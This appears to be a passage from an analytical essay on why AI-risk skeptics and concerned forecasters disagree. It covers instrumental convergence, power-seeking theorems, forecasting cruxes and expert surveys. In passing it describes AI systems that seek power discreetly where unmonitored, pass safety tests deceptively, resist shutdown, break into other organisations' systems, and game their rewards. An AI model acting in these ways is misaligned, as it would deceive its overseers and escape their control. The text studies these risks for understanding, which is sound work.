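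Governments also have to decide how to act on the figures. If they guarded against everything with high Plausibility, they would be extremely cautious, since ignorance makes almost any disaster plausible. Acting only on Belief would mean ignoring new dangers until they had caused harm. Choosing between these policies reopens the dispute over which side has to prove its case. Lohn's extra questions would still be useful, because the answers would show whether a skeptic who gives a figure of 0.1% has strong evidence of safety or only lacks evidence of danger.

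### Habits that a record could test

Some of these differences are forecasting habits that people can test. Ash, a skeptic, argued in 2023 that early versions of any substantially new technology that will be widely available in 2030 should already be on sale. People can test this rule by checking how long past products took to become common after they first went on sale. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite research by Tetlock and others which found that, on some types of question, experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates even over 25 years, though their forecasts were much less accurate than over two years. This counts against relying on base rates alone, but the research covered slow-moving variables in world politics, which are very different from a new kind of intelligence.

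Neither side claims that its habits always work. The concerned participants knew that many people had predicted huge social changes from technologies that turned out to matter little, and the skeptics knew that major changes sometimes happen quickly. A record of past cases would mostly show how often each habit fails, so both sides could accept it and still disagree about whether AI is an exception. AI's recent progress also leaves room for disagreement, because AI has improved on technical tests faster than the assumption of slow change would suggest but hasn't yet changed the economy that quickly.

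A view about how far a forecasting record on ordinary questions applies to an unprecedented event is closer to a philosophical commitment. Forecasters can't settle this by collecting a sample of similar cases, because they disagree about which cases are similar. But they can be more or less open to revising their view in response to evidence. Someone who can say in advance what record would make them trust long arguments more, or base rates less, is treating the view as one they could give up.

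Rosenberg and colleagues propose studying whether the two groups would differ in the same way in debates unrelated to AI, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than others. The first study would test the worldview hypothesis directly. If the skeptics accepted six-step arguments about nuclear war or the economy as readily as concerned people do, their distrust would be specific to the case for AI risk, and their views about AI would have to explain it.

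## Philosophical premises in the case for AI risk

Differences in worldview would probably also show up in arguments about other dangers. But the case for AI risk has its own premises about minds, goals and values, which observation alone would not settle. Several come from two papers, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by Nick Bostrom. If the concerned group accepts one of these premises and the skeptics reject it, their disagreement could be philosophical.

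### Intelligence as one capacity

Warnings about superintelligence often treat intelligence as a single capacity, so that an AI could reach the human level and then keep improving. In the classic version, from 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one, and so on. Philosophers call this the singularity hypothesis.

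One objection is that intelligence may not be a single ability that can be increased. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the suggestion that it is a messy collection of heuristics, each specific to a task. If so, an AI that became much better at programming might be no better at persuasion or military planning. Their survey is openly partisan, sorting skeptics' arguments by the mistake each supposedly makes, but they reasonably reply that a machine that had mastered all the human heuristics would still be dangerous.

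The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Even if intelligence can increase indefinitely, it may not increase explosively, because improvements become harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, and the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Suppose AI does 90% of research work instantly, while the other 10%, such as building equipment, takes as long as before. Research then becomes ten times faster, and a more intelligent AI would not speed it up further unless it could shorten the remaining 10%. Even so, a decade of research would take only a year.

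Participants in the 2023 collaboration had a similar argument. Kim, a skeptic, pointed out that books helped people write more books and trucks carried parts for more trucks, yet neither led to runaway growth. Xander, in the concerned group, replied that those inventions hadn't supplied new researchers, whereas people could add digital minds much faster than the roughly 20 years a human generation takes. Dean, another skeptic, answered that data centres and chip factories also take years to build. By this point, the argument had moved from what intelligence is to costs and construction times, which are empirical questions.

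A forecaster who rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scalable capacity should expect AI progress to be more uneven and probably slower, which would leave more time to notice problems. AI could still be dangerous, because a system might need only a few skills, such as hacking and manipulation, to do enormous harm. In a 2024 survey, the philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini treat the singularity hypothesis and the argument from power-seeking as separate arguments, and the second can succeed without the first.

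### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The standard example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

Blake, the skeptic, thought that fears of such machines rested on a "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", the idea that an AI could understand the universe better than anyone and still use its power for some narrow purpose. Blake didn't rule this out, but it didn't fit the traits they associated with the most intelligent people and animals. Some philosophers go further and argue that if there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them and act on them.

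The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from sharing it. A successful fraudster may understand honesty very well. Wesley, in the concerned group, said "the problem isn't them knowing what we meant, it's them caring".

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad offers evidence from language models instead of an argument about moral truth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors to run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence with this instruction. It suggested sensible strategies, and when Thorstad asked about infecting everyone, it refused on moral grounds.

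This is decent evidence that AI systems needn't interpret instructions as literally as Russell's example assumes. It is weaker evidence about what they will do, because a model can describe the right action and still not take it. For example, the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

The orthogonality thesis should have little effect on a forecast of AI risk. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and many skeptics agreed that an AI could have dangerous goals but denied that this was likely. Rejecting the thesis would justify a much lower forecast only if intelligence brings good values before it brings the power to do great harm, and if those values favor keeping humanity alive. A machine that discovered moral truths might instead decide that other beings deserved Earth's resources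 more.

### Whether AI systems have goals

Omohundro and Bostrom describe advanced AI systems as agents with goals. Omohundro borrowed the economists' model of a rational agent, who assigns a value to each outcome and chooses the action with the highest value on average. Thorstad and Bales have questioned whether AI systems fit this model well.

Skeptics in the 2023 collaboration often explained their doubts about AI risk in terms of sentience. Gus thought that extinction depended on an AI becoming sentient, which Gus also described as having "independent agency", and doubted that scaling up existing models would achieve that. Eve objected that language models are only models of language, with no purposes of their own. Rosenberg and colleagues report that skeptics tended to give more weight than the concerned group to futures in which AI remains a tool and affects the world much as the internet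 did.

A chess program can beat its opponent without wanting to win. It only has to choose moves that lead to victory, and find others when the opponent blocks the first ones. The word "goal" can therefore refer to wanting a result or to steering toward it. People can observe whether a machine keeps steering toward a result over weeks and through obstacles without first answering the philosophy-of-mind question of whether it really wants anything.

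Someone who denies that machines have wants, but expects them to behave just as the concerned group predicts, has no reason to lower their forecast of the risk. Expecting AI to lack persistent aims is a reason to lower it, because such a system would be unlikely to carry out a long plan against humanity. But companies have reason to build in persistence, because an AI that can finish a long project without help is worth more. Vincent, in the concerned group, expected economic incentives to push developers toward AI that acts more independently and with less supervision.

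### Three versions of instrumental convergence

Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep others from changing their goals, unless their designers explicitly counteracted this. Bostrom argued that certain means would help an agent across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means.

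Thorstad points out that the second part doesn't follow automatically from the first, and that the case for catastrophe needs a third claim.

| Claim | Comparison with people |
|---|---|
| Power would help agents with many different goals | Money would help most people get what they want |
| Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power | Most people work for money |
| They will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Almost nobody tries to rule the world |

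Thorstad would find extra money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. An AI with several goals might likewise limit how it pursues power, and it would not have to be perfectly aligned to do so. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. The third claim requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that achieving it outweighs this harm.

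Researchers have produced many systems with unintended goals. One, rewarded when fewer tomatoes looked dry, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these results but notes that many involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require.

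*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why developers might not be able to train power-seeking away. Seeking power often helps a system get useful results, which developers reward. If they punish only the power-seeking they see, they may teach the system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is monitoring it. This is a good reason to expect some power-seeking to survive training, but less clearly a reason to expect it on the scale of Thorstad's third claim.

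### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Informal arguments left many critics unconvinced, so some researchers tried to prove a version of the thesis. In the best-known result, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. They proved that, in many environments, the best strategy for most reward functions tends to lead to situations with more power.

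In a simplified case, a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, staying on is best for 75% of possible goals. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, it is best for 99% of them.

The example also shows the limits of this kind of proof. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and they may train it specifically to accept shutdown. Staying on is very different from disempowering humanity. Thorstad concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the catastrophic version.

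Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may predict little, because we can't always tell which of two options offers more power without knowing the agent's goals (for example, if one brings money and the other political influence). The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because such power would include almost everything the other options offer. This supports the concerned group's focus on extremely capable systems, but gives no reason to think such systems will exist.

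The 2023 participants debated whether limited goals would remove the danger. Eve shared an article in which Andrei Plakhov, an engineer at the Russian technology company Yandex, argued that real engineers wouldn't tell a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. They would ask for plenty of paperclips within a certain time and budget, and give little or no credit for more. Such a machine would prefer a billion paperclips in six months to a quadrillion in a year. It might still steal, evade taxes or cause fatal accidents, but it would have no reason to end the world.

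Wesley replied that Turner's later results also cover agents with limited goals. Eve objected that these results concern power-seeking in general and don't show that a machine would kill everyone for one more paperclip. Wesley agreed that the results weren't a complete proof of AI risk, but thought that in a powerful enough system, the reasoning that leads to theft could also leave people with very little control over their world.

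Each was partly right. A machine that has already made its billion paperclips might still seek more resources to protect them or to check the count. Whether it would depends on how heavily its goal penalises using resources, which designers could get right or wrong.

A forecaster who rejects the catastrophic version should lower their estimate considerably, but other dangers remain. Someone with the concerned group's median forecasts who ruled out intentional extinction by AI would still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3.5%, from accidents, side effects and human misuse. That is almost 90 times the 0.04% that the skeptics' medians imply for extinction from the same causes. The 3.5% may be too high for someone who rejects the catastrophic version, because some of the side effects that worried the concerned group would come from an AI gathering resources.

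### Whether replacement would be a catastrophe

Bostrom has defined an existential risk as a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life or to its potential for a desirable future. Under this definition, the end of humanity might not be an existential catastrophe if AI successors went on to live well, since they would also be intelligent life from Earth.

Thorstad lists three reasons philosophers might give for denying that a future without humans would be catastrophic. Some hold that creating happy people does not make the world better. Others think that future people might suffer. A third reason is that posthuman successors might be wiser and more numerous than humans.

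These reasons are much stronger when nobody dies early. If people gradually had fewer children or chose to become digital, someone could accept the result without approving of any killing. But if an AI killed eight billion people, their deaths would be terrible even if nobody had a duty to create future generations. The third reason also assumes that the successors are conscious or that their existence is valuable for some other reason. If they weren't conscious, they might build a rich civilisation that nobody experienced.

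Some skeptics in 2023 welcomed the idea of powerful AI. One, to whom Rosenberg and colleagues give no alias, expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power and would usually be upset if it didn't, because this skeptic thought its training would give it human values. Dean saw power-seeking and wide-ranging goals as positive attributes that would add to an AI's "liveliness and sentience". Such attitudes could make someone less worried about AI taking control but had little direct effect on the forecast, because the 2023 definition of existential catastrophe applied whether or not the forecaster thought the outcome was bad.

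A merger is harder to classify. If everyone became a digital mind by 2100, some people would call this human extinction and others human survival, so two forecasters who expected the same events could give different probabilities of extinction. It was the skeptics who tended to expect a merger, so part of the gap could come from how they classified it, but nobody asked participants how they would do so.

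The last premise of Carlsmith's argument, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, requires a value judgment. Carlsmith gave it 95%, while the superforecasters who reviewed the argument gave it 40%. If they had also given it 95%, the product of their six probabilities would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is still about a tenth of Carlsmith's total. Most of the difference therefore comes from the other five premises.

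### Premises that divide people

The premise that power is useful for most goals is essential to the case for AI risk, but if the skeptics and the concerned group all accept it, it explains none of their disagreement. A premise can explain disagreement only if the two sides give it different probabilities or draw different conclusions from it.

If two people have very different estimates of AI risk only because they disagree about how likely a philosophical premise is to be true, they must give the premise very different probabilities. Suppose they agree that the risk is 30% if the premise is true and 0.05% if it is false. Someone who puts the total risk at 25% must then give the premise about an 83% chance of being true, and someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% must give the premise about a 0.17% chance.

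To justify a low estimate on philosophical grounds alone, a skeptic would have to be more than 99.8% sure that a contested philosophical thesis is false. A skeptic who was 90% sure would have to put the risk at about 3%, 30 times the skeptics' median. Few philosophers would claim to be that certain about orthogonality or instrumental convergence, and the skeptics didn't speak as if they were. Gus, for instance, gave a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction. To get from 15% to 0.1%, a forecaster needs more than doubts about the AI's motives. They also need reasons to think that such an AI won't exist in time or would fail.

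### The two questions about instrumental convergence

Two of the 2023 questions came close to testing whether a philosophical premise divided the groups. The first was whether at least 40% of a hypothetical panel of 100 evolutionary biologists, complex systems researchers, neuroscientists and anthropologists would agree that most agents, once intelligent enough, would seek survival and resources as means to their ends, possibly without limit. The second was whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields showing convergent goals.

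| | Chance of "yes": concerned | Chance of "yes": skeptics | Risk if "yes": concerned | Risk if "no": concerned | Risk if "yes": skeptics | Risk if "no": skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists endorse the thesis | 50% | 30% | 21% | 21% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Researchers publish demonstrations | 65% | 14% | 21% | 21% | 0.15% | 0.10% |

The small differences in the skeptics' columns come from comparing medians. For the median person in each group, neither question had any value of information. Taken at face value, this suggests that instrumental convergence isn't what divides the two sides. Their forecasts of whether scientists would accept the thesis differed by only 20 percentage points, and their estimates of the risk would still have differed more than 100-fold if scientists did accept it.

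The medians don't show that some participants would have changed their level of concern. Five of the 11 skeptics would have become more worried if the scientists endorsed the thesis, and four of ten would have if researchers published the demonstrations. Of the eight concerned participants who answered the question about demonstrations, none would have become more worried and three would have become less worried, perhaps because they thought clear evidence of the problem would help people deal with it.

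Another explanation, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest, is that the questions were poorly worded. Both groups named instrumental convergence as important to the risk, and related questions about METR's tests and about developers shutting down a power-seeking AI were relatively strong cruxes. Participants also complained about the questions. Ume thought demonstrations would be easy to produce, Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one, and Wesley said the answer depended almost entirely on who was judging.

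Another problem with the panel question was that it concerned what scientists in other fields would say, and someone who had already thought hard about the thesis might not care whether anthropologists agreed. Its wording also went beyond the claim that power is useful, to the claim that most intelligent agents would actually pursue potentially unbounded goals.

Poor wording is therefore a plausible explanation, but it doesn't show that the philosophical premise was the source of disagreement. The METR question was about what AI models can do, and the shutdown question was about how they and their developers behave. A skeptic could change their mind about either question without changing their view of what a rational agent has reason to do.

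Blake's exchange with the moderators supports this reading. A moderator asked about an AI that is given a harmless task, such as making a dinner reservation, and tries to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Blake called this a "somewhat useful" crux but wouldn't have changed their forecast much, partly because they already found it plausible that instrumental convergence posed some real danger. Proof that such behavior had caused serious physical harm would have moved Blake a little further, because it would suggest that safeguards were failing. Blake is only one person, but they accepted much of the premise and still put the risk at 0.2%.

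### Arguments from podcast interviews

Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied a much larger group of people in *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in 2025. The September 2026 version uses interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often covers AI.

Two language models independently summarised what each guest had said about AI's effects on society and broke it down into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises that the argument needed. A third model compared their work and produced the final version. The researchers then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. For each of the 9,182 pairs, the models judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the premises that conflicted and identified the "root" conflicts, which would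 remain even if the others were resolved.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The row for definitions contains what remains after the other four rows are counted. Causes and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root conflicts, far more than their share of the premises, while values made up a ninth. In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of *AI Risk Skepticism*, both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about whether AI would advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

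The method can also detect disputes over values. Koçak and colleagues applied it to arguments about AI companions, where a third of the conflicts were over values. In one of those pairs, neither speaker disputed that a chatbot had reduced loneliness, but they disagreed about whether this could count as a substitute for human company. There were few arguments on this topic, so the larger role of values could be due to chance.

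Disputes about existential risk can still be philosophical even though this study found them to be mainly causal and predictive. "Causal" here covers any claim that one thing leads to another, so it would include the claim that having almost any goal leads an agent to seek power. One of the optimists' causal arguments was that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful, because people design it and it doesn't evolve. This argument is partly a view about what goals are and where they come from.

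The study also counts conflicts without measuring how much each one matters. A speaker might disagree with an opponent about ten causes but change their estimate of the risk only if they learned they were wrong about a particular one. Nobody asked the podcast guests for conditional forecasts, and most of the paired speakers weren't answering each other. Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that they analyse stated reasoning, which may not match private reasoning.

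About 42% of the value premises in the full set of interviews were unstated, which is a particular difficulty because the models had to infer them. Two doctoral students checked the extraction on 30 summaries and accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. This is good evidence that the models represented the summaries accurately, but the check didn't test whether the models correctly identified where two arguments conflicted.

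### The role of values

Koçak and colleagues cite the 2023 collaboration as independent support for their conclusion that the dispute isn't mainly moral. The collaboration's participants seemed to share many values. Gus said that skeptics considered even a 1% risk high, and another skeptic called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, so people don't need unusual moral views to find it alarming.

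After the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side. Skeptics were much more likely than the concerned group to list, among the best arguments for concern, that extremely dangerous possibilities require great caution even when they are unlikely. This suggests that these skeptics took the stakes seriously, though it doesn't mean they accepted the argument.

But the collaboration asked participants how likely an event was, and people with very different values can agree on that. It wasn't designed to find moral disagreements, and it didn't ask how participants would weigh the lives of people not yet born, whether digital minds matter morally, or how much present benefit they would give up to reduce the risk. People who give the same forecast could still disagree about what to do because they answer these questions differently. If two people both put the risk at 1%, one who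 counts trillions of possible future lives may want to delay advanced AI for decades, while one who cares mainly about people alive today may worry more about patients who would die waiting for treatments that AI could help discover.

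## Why the disagreement survived the exchange of arguments

Differences in values don't explain why people still disagree about the probability of a catastrophe after weeks of argument. In the 2023 collaboration, both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe and heard each other's reasons. Yet at the end the concerned group's median forecast was still 167 times the skeptics', a gap that could not have persisted under ideal conditions.

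### Conditions that would guarantee agreement

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that certain people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, summarise the theorem. Two people must end up with the same probability if:

- they have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any evidence;
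- both are rational, in that they change their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and each knows this about the other;
- their current estimates are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Two people can reach the same estimate without sharing their evidence. Suppose Lena and Omar both start by putting the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Lena then privately learns something reassuring that halves the odds, which lowers Lena's estimate to 5.3%. Omar learns something alarming that triples them, which raises Omar's estimate to 25%. When they compare estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both people then multiply the original odds by one half and by three and arrive at 1 to 6, or 14.3%.

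None of the three conditions fully held in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues say the two groups started with different priors and then got little new evidence about the future of AI from discussions and online comments. Participants could read each other's forecasts and reasons, which comes close to common knowledge, but a posted forecast may not be someone's settled estimate. Stella, in the concerned group, called theirs a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate".

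The condition about rationality also failed, because participants doubted each other's reasoning. Some said after the project that the other group had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. If Lena thinks Omar reasons badly, she can no longer infer from his 25% that he has seen something alarming.

Bostrom and colleagues note that many people doubt the theorem's relevance to real disagreements, and that its assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful. Without that assumption, two rational people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. The gap in 2023 therefore doesn't prove that anyone was irrational.

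### How the same evidence can drive people apart

A prior includes both a starting probability of catastrophe and a view of how likely each piece of evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming and if it weren't. Two people who agree on the starting probability but disagree about those likelihoods can move in opposite directions when they see the same evidence.

Suppose Lena and Omar again start at 10%, and a new AI model passes every safety test. Lena takes this as a good sign, but Omar thinks a safe model would probably make a few visible mistakes, while a deceptive one would hide them.

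| | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a perfect record if AI will cause a catastrophe | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of a perfect record if it won't | 80% | 40% |
| Risk before the test | 10% | 10% |
| Risk after one perfect record | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Risk after three perfect records | 1.4% | 47.1% |

Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. If they treat the three records as independent, each new one moves their estimates further apart. To make progress, they would have to investigate whether perfect records are a sign of safety or of deception, rather than collect more test results. Researchers could study that in present models, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so they have no example of the record that precedes one.

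Some participants in 2023 disagreed in this way, such as Vincent and Stella over very fast economic growth. This kind of disagreement also fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that many disputes in podcast interviews stemmed from different beliefs about causes, since people with different causal beliefs will read the same event differently. But skeptics and concerned participants more often disagreed about how much an event would matter than about whether it was good or bad news. For example, almost everyone thought that an AI writing and deploying new AI software on its own would be a bad sign, and the only exception was someone whose estimate wouldn't have changed.

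### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the 2023 collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared how each group described its own case with how the other group described it.

The concerned group reproduced four of the skeptics' six main themes: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the case for concern is mostly theoretical, and people can probably control dangerous AI. The skeptics reproduced five of the concerned group's six: base rates are a poor guide to something so new, progress is fast, alignment is hard, instrumental convergence is likely, and developers have incentives to be careless. Blake, a skeptic, even complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" when imitating the concerned group.

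The missing themes were important. The concerned group's summary had no separate heading for the skeptics' doubts that AI would want to harm people, or for their view that 2100 is too soon. The skeptics' summary left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right, the starting point Teshi called "default-failure". But participants had room for only three arguments, so they may have understood these points and left them out because they thought them weak. Some did mention them. Quentin, in the concerned group, thought the most interesting skeptical point was how long it could take to build AI into the economy.

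Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding an argument may involve more than being able to summarise it, and that this deeper understanding may take longer to reach. They also didn't ask participants during the project whether they felt understood. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while in the concerned group six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. A stricter test would have been to ask each side to write the other's case, then check whether supporters of that case could tell the imitations from arguments written by their own side.

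The researchers call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. It would be surprising if people who could state most of each other's case differed more than 100-fold simply because they misunderstood it.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Many experts outside such studies don't know the case for concern well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Of these experts, 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which can't be right if the remaining 37% knew at least a little about it.)

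The experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried. Field describes two clusters of belief. People in the first, who knew less about alignment research, saw AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, while people in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own.

This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to study them. Safety researchers, who are familiar with the concepts and worried, may account for much of the correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship programme Field belonged to. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part. The most worried experts also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a skeptic could argue that their worry comes from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work.

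A before-and-after comparison is better suited to measuring the arguments' effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the case with him for 35 minutes and raised objections, before the audience asked questions.

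Eighty-nine people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges before the event and again afterward. The table omits the one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | No change | Lowered it |
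|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, and none of the self-described experts became more worried. Only two experts lowered their estimates, so the apparent reversal may be due to chance. We would expect this general pattern if people were responding reasonably, because an argument should change someone's estimate when they first take it in, not each time they hear it again. People who don't change their estimates after a debate may have adjusted to its arguments years earlier.

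The event is weaker evidence about how persuasive the case is to people in general. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median answer before the talk was already 40–60%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers afterward, and one of the two was studying the effect of his own speech. They also did not check whether the changes lasted.

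People who knew more about the subject weren't more worried at the start, unlike those in Field's survey. Perhaps experts who know the case for worrying and reject it rarely spend an evening hearing it again.

Unfamiliarity can explain some of the disagreement among people who have never studied AI risk, but not much of the gap in 2023, when skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and ended with a median risk estimate of 0.12%.

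### The search for confirming evidence

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the similar stalemate in the 2022 tournament. They argue that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had methodically weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule, but is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon embarrass them. Someone who makes an extreme forecast about next year may soon have to explain it, but nobody will have to explain a forecast about 2100 for decades.

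Their evidence is that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated other people's forecasts. Simple carelessness with probabilities would have made their short-range forecasts extreme too. People who mostly notice opinions like their own, however, tend to overestimate how many others share them.

Both findings have other plausible explanations. A person who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100, even if they weighed the evidence fairly. And people whose colleagues worry about AI could overestimate the general level of worry without searching for confirmation. The findings are consistent with biased search but don't show that it caused the extreme forecasts.

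The same mechanism could also keep skeptics from changing their minds. A skeptic who forecasts 0.1% for 2100 risks no more embarrassment than someone who forecasts 25%. Nobody will be left to criticise the forecast if everyone dies, and it will look good in every year without a catastrophe.

But the pattern that Karger and colleagues found among believers is less clear among superforecasters. Superforecasters predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts did, so they knew what the other side thought. They also forecast less AI progress in the short term than the experts did, so their low expectations extended to questions that could be checked. Those short-term forecasts turned out to be too low, but people can wrongly expect slow progress without having searched for evidence in a biased way.

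The skeptics in 2023 also read the case for concern at length, which suggests they weren't avoiding unwelcome evidence, though they may have read it mainly to find flaws. A simpler explanation for why they hardly changed their minds is that they had already met many of the arguments in the tournament, and the project produced few new facts. To test for bias, researchers could give both groups the same unfamiliar findings, some alarming and some reassuring, and see whether people judge a finding's quality by which side it helps.

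Personal stakes and temperament may matter too. Someone whose career and friendships centre on AI safety would have a lot to lose by deciding that the danger is tiny, while a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait, and measuring them would not show whose forecast was better.

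### Whose change of mind counts

For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Soares) would say they had halved their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe.

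| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Skeptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |

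These are medians, so the figures in a row may come from different people. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecast, and the other two would have become less worried. The concerned group gave superforecasters more weight than the skeptics gave alignment researchers, but each group gave much more weight to its own side.

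The alignment researchers' question was also the one expected to widen the gap most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic who put it at 0.0000001%, the lowest forecast in the study. Riley saw a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates and would have lowered the forecast to 15% if they did, which implies raising it to 33.75% if they didn't. Claire saw a 1% chance and would have kept the same forecast either way.

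The compromise between their two probabilities is about 4.8%, so the expected gap after the answer is 0.048 × 15 + 0.952 × 33.75, or about 32.9 points, compared with 30 today. On the study's logarithmic measure, the gap widens by 10.33%. (Rosenberg and colleagues' figure of 33.1 points seems to mix the two scales, as in the example of Blake and Yael.)

The expected gap again widens because of the compromise probability. With Riley's own 20%, it would stay at 30 points. Even if the researchers became less worried, only Riley would move, since no announcement by these five people would bring Claire closer to Riley.

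People may follow a peer's change of mind out of deference to someone they respect, or because they take the change as evidence that the peer has discovered something. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely here, although the behavior could look like tribal loyalty. Gus, a skeptic, said that alignment researchers' thinking seemed very different from their own, and that any effect of the researchers changing their minds would depend on why they had done so.

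Someone who treats a group's change of mind as evidence has to ask how much more likely that change would be if the new view were true. Suppose Lena thinks that a group she trusts would halve its risk estimates in 60% of cases where the danger had really fallen and 10% of cases where it hadn't. The group's change of mind is then six times as likely if the danger has fallen, which is strong evidence. If she thinks another group would halve its estimates in 30% of cases whether or not the danger had fallen, its change of mind gives her no evidence. Researchers could distinguish this use of evidence from deference by first giving Lena all the trusted group's reasons. If she changed her estimate again on hearing that those reasons had persuaded the group, she would be deferring to its judgment, at least in part.

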